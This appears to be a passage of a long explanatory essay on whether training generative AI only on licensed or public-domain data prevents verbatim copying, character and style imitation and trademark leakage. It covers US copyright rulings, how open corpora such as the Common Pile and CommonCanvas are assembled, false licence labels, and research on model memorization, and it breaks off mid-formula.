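# Training AI only on licensed or public-domain data: what it prevents and what it does not

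## Licensed training data and the harms it is meant to prevent

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, pictures, music or code after training on a large collection of existing works. Most developers have gathered that collection from the public web, where copyright covers much of the material and few authors agreed to the use. A smaller number train only on a licensed corpus, in which every work is licensed for that use, openly licensed or in the public domain. These developers want a lawful and fair supply of data. Often they also hope that the model will not reproduce other people's novels, characters or logos, or imitate a living illustrator's style. Whether a licensed corpus prevents this depends partly on the law and partly on how models work.

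### How a model learns from existing works

A language model learns by predicting text. The developer's software cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the training program computes a loss:

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The loss is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, slightly to lower the loss, and moves on to more text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a large corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, describes this first long training run as the stage at which a model acquires the structure of language and broad knowledge of the world.

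Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise step by step. In training, the program adds a known amount of noise to a captioned picture and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the estimate. After training on enough pictures at enough noise levels, the network can start with pure noise and a caption and gradually produce a new image.

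Both procedures leave behind only the model's weights, not files of the works. But a language model's loss on a passage is lowest when it predicts every token correctly, and nothing in that objective by itself stops the model from storing the passage verbatim. The weights also capture what thousands of works have in common, which is why a model can draw a giraffe in a spacesuit without a photograph of one in its training data.

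### Four grounds for using a work

Developers who say that their data is "licensed" may mean several things, and the differences matter for what they can promise.

A work is in the public domain when its copyright has expired, when the law never granted it one (as with US federal government documents) or when the owner has given up the rights. Developers may train on such a work without anyone's consent, so they can use the novels of a writer who died in 1900. Public-domain status does not extend to copyrighted material quoted in the work. Kandpal and colleagues warn that a public-domain government report may quote passages from books still in copyright.

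An open licence, such as the Creative Commons licence CC BY or the MIT licence for software, lets anyone use, change and share a work, often on condition of attribution. Someone who put holiday photographs online under CC BY in 2008 gave a very wide permission, but can hardly have had image generators in mind. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that rights holders whose openly licensed works are in their corpus may not have contemplated the training of language models, but they point out that most open licences grant rights in "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". This wording is good evidence of permission but weaker evidence of consent, if consent means a rights holder's agreement to AI training in particular. Attribution is also harder for a model's output than for a dataset. A developer can easily credit authors when passing on a dataset, but the same paper notes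 that tracing an output back to the works that influenced it remains an open research problem.

According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, existing AI licensing agreements routinely set rules on how a model may display summaries of the licensed material, how long the developer may keep the data, how it must report usage and attribute sources, and who bears certain legal risks. Most outsiders cannot check these rules because the terms of many agreements are confidential. A developer can also pay for data without getting the copyright owner's permission. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts how Ross Intelligence, a legal-research startup, could not get a licence for material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research platform, and bought training memos from another company instead. The people who drafted those memos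 had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write.

Specific consent is the clearest ground for training on a work, and some licences now provide for it. The Copyright Clearance Center, a US body that licenses text on behalf of many publishers, added AI rights to its existing licences for companies' internal use and later announced a separate licence for training AI systems. Both are opt-in. However, rights holders can consent only for what they own. An illustrator may agree to training on a drawing of a toy shop, but if the drawing includes a famous cartoon mouse in the shop window, someone else holds the rights to the mouse. The mouse is an embedded work, meaning a protected work that appears inside a licensed one.

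### The harms and the legal test for each

The most obvious harm is verbatim copying, where a model outputs a photograph or a page of a novel exactly or almost exactly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026, updated 17 November), a copyright owner who sues over such an output in the US must prove that the defendant actually copied the work and that the output is "substantially similar" to it.

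Copyright owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they often prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work, meaning an opportunity to see it. For an AI output, the work's presence in the training data could show access. Substantial similarity tests whether one work takes enough protected expression from another to count as a copy, and the Congressional Research Service calls it difficult to define. Some courts compare the "total concept and feel" of the two works, while others ask whether an ordinary reasonable person would fail to tell them apart. In leading cases, courts consider both how much the defendant took and how important that part was to the original.

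Copyright infringement requires copying, so two photographers who independently take the same picture of the same bridge do not infringe each other's copyright. This requirement is the main legal attraction of a licensed corpus, which works, or ought to work, like a clean room, where people make something without access to the protected work it might resemble. If a developer can show that a novel was never in the corpus, the plaintiff loses the easiest way to prove copying. The novel may still reach the model in other ways, since a user can describe it in a prompt and a licensed document can quote it.

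Protected characters are harder to avoid, because a character can have its own copyright, separate from that of any film or book it appears in. A picture of the character in a new pose and setting may therefore infringe even if it matches no existing frame. Disney and Universal are suing the image service Midjourney over outputs that they say include characters from the *Star Wars*, *Frozen* and *Minions* films.

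Style mimicry is the production of new works that look or read like a particular artist's without copying any one of them. Artists resent it, and training only on licensed data is meant to prevent it, but copyright mostly permits it. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, and courts generally treat an artist's overall style as free for anyone to use. A generated song that imitates a singer's manner and simulates their voice may infringe no copyright, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it might still violate state right-of-publicity laws or federal trademark law.

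Finally, trademark leakage is the appearance in outputs of logos, brand names, watermarks or other signs that identify a business. Trademark law exists so that buyers can tell who stands behind a product, and liability depends mainly on whether a commercial use of a sign is likely to confuse them about that. Copying is not required, so a firm that invents a name on its own can still infringe an older mark if customers would confuse the two. Getty Images brought a trademark claim in England over imitations of its watermark in pictures generated by Stability AI's models. Excluding a logo from the training data can make it rarer in outputs, and proof of the exclusion may defeat a copyright claim over the logo, but it is no defence to a trademark claim if the logo still appears.

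### The lawsuits over training

Most of the American litigation concerns an earlier step, the copying involved in assembling and using the training data. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of more than 150 suits by copyright owners against AI companies. The usual defence is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, where a "transformative" purpose helps the defendant; the nature of the copied work; the amount taken; and the effect on the market for the work. Much of the value of licensing is that a developer with a valid licence for every work does not need this defence.

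In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models, and each found the training in their case to be fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* the judge considered generative AI "quintessentially transformative" and also approved Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought. Anthropic lost only on its downloading of pirated books into a permanent "central library". The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their lawyers, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The sum is better read as payment for acquiring books unlawfully than as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, which is how *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) presents it. On that judge's reasoning, a developer can buy books, scan them and train on them without a licence and without infringing copyright.

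The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for the developer and was less troubled by the use of pirate libraries, but he criticised the plaintiffs for failing to develop evidence of harm to their market. In his view, competition from AI-written books that copy nothing could still weigh against fair use, and in other cases might do so decisively. The *Bartz* judge disagreed with this "market dilution" theory. The dispute is particularly relevant to style mimicry because, if courts accept the theory, large numbers of lawful imitations could help make the training that produced them unlawful.

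On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training when it decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's contractors had written about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judicial opinions, and Ross used them to train a search engine that answered lawyers' questions. The trial court had found that 2,243 headnotes were copied beyond reasonable dispute. The appeals court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The court found the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on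 someone else's editorial* (2026).

Ross's product returned only passages from judicial opinions, which are in the public domain, and never showed users a headnote. Ross still lost because of the inputs it used. A developer with a licensed corpus is in the opposite position, since its inputs are in order but its outputs can still be challenged.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The court noted that Ross's system was not generative, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the decision may therefore matter little to the suits over generative AI. Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed other differences from the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the headnotes are legal summaries of fairly low creativity, and Ross competed more directly with their owner. Rights holders read the ruling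 more broadly, as in Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling for misapplying merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The fourth fair use factor, market harm, is the part of the case that matters most for licensing. The trial court had already counted harm to Thomson Reuters' right to sell its data for training. On appeal, the judges found, in words that Mills quotes, that a market for licensing headnotes as AI training text was "rapidly developing". Mills concludes that fair use fails wherever such a market exists or is emerging, which overstates a holding that also rested on direct competition and a near-identical purpose. Still, under the court's reasoning, every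 new licensing deal becomes evidence that unlicensed training deprives owners of a sale. This is somewhat circular, because the dispute is over whether owners may charge for training at all, and both California judges had declined to count lost training fees as market harm.

The US government has also taken sides. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, urging the court to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law. The White House takes the same view but has said that the courts should settle the matter. The Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that some training will qualify as fair use and some will not. Several bills in Congress would make developers liable for training on copyrighted material or require them to disclose what they used. Anyone planning a model at the end of 2026 has to either guess which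 of these positions will prevail or obtain data that they can legally train on regardless of the outcome.

### The case for licensed data

Such data has become easier to obtain. The Copyright Alliance, which represents US copyright owners, keeps a running list of deals in *AI Licensing* (2025) and describes the market as "robust and expanding". Its *Organizations That Offer AI Licenses for Creative Works* lists bodies that can license many owners' works in one transaction, including the music societies GEMA in Germany and STIM in Sweden. According to the Alliance's *Bringing Law and Order to the AI Wild West*, smaller firms such as Bria and ProRata.ai struck most of the early deals while larger companies held back. The Alliance has an interest in this market, and scholars disagree about whether collective licensing can work at the scale of AI training. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates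 that paying a training set's authors, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars, which partly explains why their own project relies on open licences and the public domain.

Supporters argue first from fairness. People who made the works rarely agreed to their use in training, and many objected when they learned of it. As evidence, Kandpal and colleagues cite a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI companies' crawlers. A developer who respects those refusals can also be more open about its data. Unlicensed material limits what a developer can share, and the Pile, an earlier public dataset, drew takedown demands under US copyright law. Researchers who study memorization or audit training data need the corpus itself, which developers can share more safely if it is licensed.

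Rights holders also argue that licensing sustains the supply of good work. In comments of October 2025, the Copyright Alliance (2025) denied that licensing impedes AI. It argued that AI would instead be hindered by a system that undermines licensing, weakens the incentive to create, and leaves future models to learn from more synthetic material and less original human work. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) likewise presents licensing as a foundation for innovation. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences, calls licensing the most pragmatic way to respect rights while enabling innovation. One can allow for self-interest and still find the core of this argument persuasive, because developers need a continuing supply of new writing, pictures and music, and people need a reason to make them.

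These arguments all concern inputs, and they would hold even if licensed training did not change what a model produces. A separate argument, about outputs, is that a model cannot reproduce what it was not trained on. This argument is very strong for long verbatim passages, since the chance that a model will write a page of a particular novel without having been trained on the text is negligible. It weakens as the protected material gets simpler. A cartoon character may consist of a few shapes and colours that a user can describe in a sentence, and a logo may be simpler still. A painter's style may consist of habits that many other painters share, including some whose work is in the public domain.

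## How a licensed corpus is built and how unlicensed works enter it

Leaving a work out of training protects its owner only if the work is absent from the data. Nobody can read millions of documents to check, so developers rely on rules about sources and on licence labels that other people have attached. The best-documented text corpus built this way is the Common Pile, which Kandpal and colleagues assembled in late 2024. It holds about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, code, court decisions, old books, wikis and transcribed videos.

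### Choosing a rule and finding sources

The team first had to decide which licences count as open. They used the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition 2.1, which requires that anyone may use, change and share a work for any purpose. CC BY, CC BY-SA and the MIT licence meet this standard. CC BY-SA is a "share-alike" licence, which requires anyone who releases an adapted version of a work to do so on the same terms. Creative Commons licences with a non-commercial or no-derivatives clause don't qualify, because they restrict how people may use or adapt the work.

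The team then looked for large bodies of text whose copyright status is settled by law or custom. US patents and federal documents are in the public domain, and when the team collected its data, so were American books published before 1929. Britain's parliamentary debates carry a licence similar to CC BY, and most large wikis are openly licensed.

The team could use only part of some other sources. Authors on one large preprint server choose a licence for each paper, so the team took full text only from papers under open licences. It took the abstract of every paper, because the server releases all abstracts under CC0, a waiver of rights. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, discussions about a project inherit the project's licence. After checking those licences, the team could use discussions from 10 million of the 19 million projects.

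### Reading a licence and asking who granted it

Ordinary web pages are harder to check. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes periodic copies of a large part of the web, and the team searched 52 snapshots for pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. A marker may cover only a small part of a page. For example, a news site that credits one CC BY photograph will match the search even if all its articles are under ordinary copyright. People therefore checked the 1,000 domains that supplied the most text and kept only the 537 where the licence covered all the text.

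Nearly half of the largest domains with an open-licence marker failed a human check, though this figure counts domains rather than pages. Automatic searches also miss works that are open. Many sites show their licence as a picture of a badge, which text-processing software tends to overlook. Some authors write "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to "CC-BY", and it is not obvious how a program should treat either.

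Even a correctly read licence is invalid if the person who attached it did not own the work, so the team rejected three convenient sources: OpenAlex, a large catalogue of scholarly works with unreliable licence data; YouTube Commons, a collection of transcripts of videos marked CC BY; and a dataset of comments from the discussion site Hacker News. In place of YouTube Commons, they hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own speech under an open licence, and transcribed 1.1 million videos. They also removed wikis that seemed to consist largely of other people's song lyrics or transcripts. For open-access books, they looked for a licence statement in the book itself as well as in the catalogue.

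### Cleaning and removing duplicates

Before training, software discards text that is not in English, badly scanned pages and toxic language, and replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. These filters improve the text but do not check who owns it. If a pirated novel has passed the licence check, its good English will help it pass these filters too.

Removing duplicates does not help much either. The procedure treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words or tokens). Suppose two 5,000-word essays quote the same 300-word passage from a modern novel. The passage contains 281 runs of 20 words and each essay contains 4,981, so the overlap is under 6%. Both essays stay in the corpus, and the model trains on the passage twice.

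A model may see an unlicensed work many times during training. Good openly licensed text is scarce, so the team repeated its better sources up to six times in a training run of one trillion tokens, and some sources up to 16 times in a run of two trillion. Any unlicensed work that slips into a small, high-quality source is repeated along with it.

### Stricter and looser rules

Other teams use different criteria for what to include. The strictest are those of *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025), which built a collection of mostly governmental and legal text. It put each source through up to three tests, asking whether the material was free of copyright when created, whether it has since entered the public domain, and, if neither is true, whether its licence gives a developer enough freedom. CC BY material passes the last test only when crediting the owner is practical,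 as with EU documents that all come from one institution. CC BY-SA material never passes, which excludes Wikipedia.

The reason is partly contractual. A court might find that training is fair use and still hold a developer to the terms on which it received the text. Bommarito and colleagues, who built KL3M, asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a developer could comply with its licence. The foundation replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough, since everyone who receives the content must get the notice. Bommarito and colleagues concede that this is only the foundation's reading. If that reading is right, most language models breach the licence, and so does any model trained on the Common Pile that does not meet those terms.

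Even these tests leave room for judgement. Bommarito and colleagues count the UK's Open Government Licence among frameworks that restrict computational analysis, yet their corpus includes British legislation published under it. They also treat publications in the US federal depository library programme as public domain because the libraries must offer them for free public use, though free access to a book does not obviously mean that its copyright has ended.

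The Open License Corpus lets users choose how much risk to accept. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the corpus's 228 billion tokens into public-domain text, permissively licensed software and works that require attribution. The public-domain part has only 31 billion tokens, and 86% of it is legal text. More than half of the corpus depends on attribution licences, and Min and colleagues admit that nobody knows what attribution would mean for a language model. They also include Hacker News comments as MIT-licensed, a classification that Kandpal's team disputes.

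Common Corpus, which has about two trillion tokens in many languages, accepts more sources than the Common Pile. It includes both of the larger sources that the Common Pile refused. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, used OpenAlex's licence data to select scientific papers and took transcripts of some two million YouTube videos marked CC BY. For old books and newspapers, they relied on the word of established libraries or on their own rules about the author's lifespan and the work's date. Bommarito and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that even a cursory look at Common Corpus turned up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed content. They gave no figure, and Langlais and colleagues published their fuller account of the corpus two months later.

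*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) gives a better indication. It began with Common Corpus's 112 billion German tokens and kept 70 billion after applying stricter licensing and quality criteria. It does not separate the two causes, so the share lost to doubtful licences is unknown. Gienapp and colleagues follow the same Open Definition as Kandpal's team but are more trusting. They accept, without auditing them, the licences that libraries, universities and other established providers declare, and almost a tenth of their corpus comes from YouTube Commons.

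| Corpus | CC BY | CC BY-SA | Basis for trusting a licence | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Sometimes | Never | Legal review of 16 chosen sources | 132 million documents |
| Open License Corpus | In a separate tier | In a separate tier | Licence stated in the metadata | 228 billion tokens |
| Common Pile | Yes | Yes | Confidence that the owner granted it, with manual checks | 8 terabytes |
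| German Commons | Yes | Yes | Reputation of the provider | 155 billion tokens |
| Common Corpus | Yes | Yes | Libraries, catalogue data and rules on age | 2 trillion tokens |

A developer who says a model was trained only on "open" data could mean any row of this table. I expect the corpora in the lower rows to contain more unlicensed work, but nobody has taken a random sample from each corpus and traced who owns the works.

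### False licences

Attaching a licence to someone else's work is usually called licence laundering, and it need not be deliberate. A fan may upload a film clip to YouTube and tick the Creative Commons box, or a researcher may put a standard software licence on a folder of downloaded books.

The best-known case is Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it circulated under an MIT license label, although the books' copyright owners had not given permission. A program that selected datasets by their labels would have accepted all of it.

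Jewitt and colleagues tried to measure how often licence labels go wrong as data is reused. They followed 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence. One popular language model carries the permissive Apache licence, but of the 21 datasets listed for it, nine declare no licence and three have share-alike licences.

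These percentages count a dataset at least once for every application that depends on it, and a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked. The researchers could also study only models that name their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. A missing label does not prove that anyone's rights were infringed. The figures do not measure how much unlicensed text is in the Common Pile, whose makers screened for this problem, but they do show what would happen to a developer who built a "licensed" corpus by downloading whatever has a permissive label.

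Terms that restrict reuse of a work are mostly lost before they reach the application. Share-alike terms, for example, reached it in only 4.7% of the chains that began with them, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. Even among permissively labelled datasets, only 2.3% include both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of 124,278 similar chains. Without that notice, a developer cannot easily check whether the person who granted the licence had the right to do so.

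### Licences that cover only the collection

A licence label can also be genuine but not cover the works in the dataset. Someone who gathers ten million web pages may have rights in their selection and arrangement and can license those rights, but the pages still belong to their authors. Many large web datasets, such as Dolma and FineWeb, use the ODC-By licence, whose terms do not cover the individual documents. Kandpal and colleagues therefore do not count such datasets as openly licensed.

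The same confusion arises with pictures. LAION-5B, a list of billions of image web addresses and captions, came out under the MIT licence. The list may be free to use, but many of the photographs at those addresses are not. A careful developer can avoid this mistake by checking what each licence applies to, so collection licences are the easiest of these problems to solve.

### Embedded works

Embedded works, like the cartoon mouse in the illustrator's toy shop, are much harder to deal with, because a licence can be granted honestly by the right person and read correctly, yet still not cover them. They also turn up in text, such as when a speaker reads out a modern poem in a lecture released under CC BY.

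CommonCanvas, a family of image generators trained on Creative Commons pictures, is the standard example of building a licensed corpus. Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) started from a research collection of 100 million photographs and other media on the photo-sharing site Flickr, and downloaded the pictures again at high resolution. After they excluded those with a no-derivatives clause, 67 million were left. About 26 million of these were licensed for commercial use, under CC BY or CC BY-SA, and the rest for non-commercial use only. Only the 26 million would qualify under the Common Pile's rule.

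Gokaslan and colleagues illustrate their method with a Creative Commons picture of Snoopy. A corpus built by sorting files by licence would include that picture. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the CommonCanvas training set as free of Marvel and Disney characters, but its figures show the model's pictures of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse beside what the captions call a "dataset instance" of each.

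Removing embedded works would take a different kind of check. A developer would need software that can recognise every protected character and artwork, even when it is partly hidden in the background, such as Snoopy on a mug. Such software generally has to learn from pictures of the works it is meant to keep out. This may be practical for famous characters, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for a mural by a little-known painter behind a wedding party. Nobody has a good count of how many pictures in a corpus like this contain embedded works.

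### Synthetic data

Text or pictures made by another model pose a less direct risk. Suppose a developer trains a model on unlicensed novels, has it write a million stories and releases them under an open licence. Even if no novel was copied into the file, the stories may contain memorized passages or characters, and they pass on some of what the first model learned from the novels. It is also unsettled whether the developer is entitled to license the stories, so the Common Pile avoids text generated by language models.

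The corpus still contains some model-generated text, despite a filter meant to exclude it. One of the small task datasets listed as included is based on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and language models at the AI company Anthropic, and the models' half of those conversations is synthetic. It entered the corpus under an Apache and MIT label. It is a tiny part of the eight terabytes and may be harmless.

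Sometimes a model also rewrites public-domain material. Langlais and colleagues repaired errors in scanned books and newspapers with a program based on Llama 3, a language model from Meta whose training data was not limited to licensed works. The program rarely changes correct words, they say, but on badly damaged pages it can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool", filling gaps with plausible text. A nineteenth-century newspaper column restored this way is partly the work of a modern model. There is a small chance that it contains a sentence from a living author, and the Common Pile avoids this risk by discarding its worst scans.

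### Captions and other borrowed parts

An image generator needs a caption for each training picture, but only about 31% of CommonCanvas's pictures came with any text, and much of that text was useless. The most common caption in the Flickr collection, appearing 184,889 times, was the name that an Olympus camera writes into its files. Gokaslan and colleagues therefore used a program called BLIP-2 to write new captions. BLIP-2 had been trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million pictures and captions from the open web.

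They call this technique "telephoning", after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along. The supplement to *CommonCanvas* (2024) sets it out formally. Let D₁ be a collection of pictures x with captions y, and D₂ a collection of pictures without captions. A captioner q first learns from D₁ by maximizing

Σ log q(y | x)

An image generator p then learns from D₂, using captions that q supplies, by maximizing

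Σ E[log p(x | y)], with y drawn from q(y | x)

Here E is the average over the captions that q might write. The web pictures in D₁ do not appear in the second formula and affect the generator only through q's short captions. A picture of Snoopy gets the caption "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and a generator given that caption may draw some other dog.

Gokaslan and colleagues also make a legal argument that BLIP-2 might not infringe copyright even if it repeated a web caption word for word, because the US Copyright Office regards many short phrases as too slight to protect. Both arguments are good on the copying of LAION's pictures and captions, but they don't cover Snoopy, because his picture is in D₂. The generator trains on that picture even if a vague caption leaves out his name.

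In the supplement to *CommonCanvas*, the captioning model BLIP-2 describes one test picture as "an image of elsa from frozen" and another as "pikachu", repeated ten times. It could do so because it had already learned the characters' names and appearances. If it does the same with an untitled Creative Commons photograph of a Pikachu toy, the photograph becomes a labelled picture of Pikachu, and the generator learns to connect the name with the yellow animal. A captioner trained on the open web can thus make an embedded work easier to call up with a prompt than if the picture had kept its camera's file name.

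CommonCanvas also took its image autoencoder and text encoder from Stable Diffusion models, which Stability AI had developed with subsets of LAION-5B. Like many diffusion models, CommonCanvas works on compressed images rather than pixels. The autoencoder compresses each picture by a factor of eight in height and in width, and later turns the generator's compressed result back into a full picture. The text encoder converts the user's words into numbers that guide the generator.

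The text encoder probably brings in more from unlicensed works than the autoencoder does. An autoencoder mostly learns how to represent edges, textures and colours, so it probably retains little of any one artist's work. A text encoder trained on captioned web pictures has learned which words go with which images. It may place "Spider-Man" close to other words for masked heroes and red-and-blue costumes before the generator's training even begins. The description "trained only on Creative Commons images" therefore applies to CommonCanvas's generator but not to the complete system.

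Text corpora can also rely on tools trained on other data. Kandpal and colleagues trained their own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, on openly licensed text so that their whole system would be built from such text. But they transcribed the YouTube videos in their corpus with Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI trained on audio from the web. Whisper mostly transcribes what the speaker said, so the risk that it adds unlicensed text is slight. If they had ruled out all such tools, they would have lost 470,000 hours of speech.

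### Commercial models

Several companies sell image or video generators on the promise that their training data is licensed. When Adobe introduced Firefly in March 2023, it said it had trained the model on pictures from Adobe Stock, its marketplace for photographs and illustrations, along with openly licensed and public-domain work. Adobe maintained that its agreement with Stock contributors already allowed training, and it did not let them opt out. That September it began paying them a bonus based on the number of their pictures used in training and on how often customers had licensed those pictures over a year. Adobe may well have had permission, but many contributors had uploaded their pictures before Firefly existed, and it is hard to say that they consented to the training.

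In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the pictures used to train Adobe's Firefly were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, a rival whose training data Adobe's marketing had implicitly criticised. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepted such pictures. Adobe replied that it moderates every submission to exclude trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. But moderators cannot tell from a Midjourney landscape whose paintings shaped it, so a marketplace that accepts AI-generated pictures supplies synthetic data along with a valid licence from the uploader.

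Getty Images launched its generator with the chipmaker Nvidia in September 2023 and said it had trained it only on its "creative" library, leaving out news and celebrity photographs. That should reduce the number of embedded logos and famous faces. Getty promised contributors a recurring share of revenue, based partly on the number of their files and partly on their ordinary licensing income. Bria, which licenses pictures from stock agencies and other owners, says it pays them according to how much their works influenced each output. Tracing an output to its sources is still an open research problem, so these payments must be estimates. Moonvalley, whose video generator Marey went on general sale in 2025, says it trained only on licensed footage.

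None of these companies released its full training set, so outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust. Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation that certified Bria in January 2024, reviews what a company submits about its data. This provides some scrutiny, but much less than searching the files would. Adobe and Getty also promise to cover certain legal claims against business customers. A customer may reasonably value that promise more than a list of sources, but it shows only that the company thinks it can afford the risk. The HH-RLHF conversations in the Common Pile are easy to find because its makers published its list of sources. Midjourney's pictures had been in Firefly's training data for about a year before a news report revealed this to the public.

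## Memorization of licensed works

A model trained only on validly licensed files can still output some of them word for word. Training works the same way whether or not a file is licensed, so a model can memorize a CC BY photograph as easily as a pirated one.

In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) define memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a training item if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that item from the model. Memorization happens during training, before any user types a prompt. They call it extraction when a user intentionally obtains the copy, and regurgitation when the model outputs the copy regardless of the user's intent. They add that developers influence how much a model memorizes through the data they choose and how they train the model.

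### Why models memorize

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorization. Training on a paragraph once adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that text more likely, and training on later text partly undoes the adjustment. Programmers copy the MIT licence into many projects, so its wording gets many such adjustments.

A distinctive item may need far fewer appearances, for reasons that are easiest to see in a diffusion model. Suppose the training set consists of pictures x₁, x₂, … xₙ, and y is one of them with random noise of size σ added. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean picture, and the estimate with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of the training pictures:

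x̂(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for pictures close to y. When little noise is left, the nearest picture has almost all the weight, so a generator that followed this rule exactly would output only its training pictures. Real generators produce new pictures because they only approximate this optimal rule.

A picture that appears 100 times in the data contributes 100 terms to the sum, so it has 100 times the weight of a single copy. If the user supplies a caption, only pictures with that caption count, and if only one photograph has it, the sum has a single term. A long, unusual prompt can therefore make the model reproduce one training item. A large network can come closer to the optimum than a small one, especially if the training set is small and the training is long.

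Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when image generators begin to copy their training data. They trained models on different numbers of face photographs. Every model produced good pictures after about the same amount of training, but the training time before copying began grew in proportion to the number of photographs. A developer with a tenth of the photographs therefore has about a tenth of the time before copying starts. Larger sets delayed copying even when every model had seen each of its photographs the same number of times. Above a certain number of photographs, which depends on the network, copying did not begin however long the model was trained.

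Sound generators show a similar pattern. *Generation or Replication* (2023) looked for copied training clips in the output of TANGO, a diffusion model that makes sounds from text descriptions. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), the 2023 study showed that memorization grows as the training set shrinks.

None of these causes depends on a licence, but licensed corpora tend to be small, and developers make up for that by repeating the data. The image set used to train CommonCanvas is less than 3% the size of LAION, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). A model trained on the smaller set would go through each picture more than 30 times as often as a model trained on LAION for the same number of steps.

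### Copies from image generators

Two studies from 2023 gave the first large counts of memorized pictures, both for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures from the open web. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training set and gave the model each caption 500 times. They then looked for captions that kept producing almost the same picture, on the theory that a model that does this has probably memorized a training picture. From 175 million outputs they recovered 94 training pictures by a strict automatic measure, and 109 when they checked by eye. Most of these had at least 100 copies in the data.

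The same team found that a model can sometimes memorize a picture that isn't repeated in its training data. They tried the 500 most unusual pictures in the training data of Imagen, a Google model, and extracted three, each of which appeared there only once. They also trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a research collection of 50,000 thumbnails, and recovered about 1,280 of them, or 2.5%. For Stable Diffusion the figure was under 0.03%, even among the pictures most likely to have been memorized. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute all of it to the size of the training set.

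In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 training captions chosen at random, without singling out duplicates, and compared them with 12 million training pictures. Nearly 2% of the generated pictures closely resembled a training picture. That figure includes partial copies, such as the same sofa under a different painting. The true rate may be higher, because they searched only a small part of the training data.

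Nobody appears to have published either kind of test on CommonCanvas. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* presents training on openly licensed or public-domain pictures as a natural way to avoid memorizing copyrightable expression. This is not quite right for Creative Commons photographs, which are still under copyright. A model that memorizes one has still copied it, though the license may permit the copy.

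### How probable a copy is

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may give a memorized passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Researchers therefore describe extraction by a probability. If a single sample reproduces a passage with probability p, it fails to do so with probability 1 − p, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one copy is

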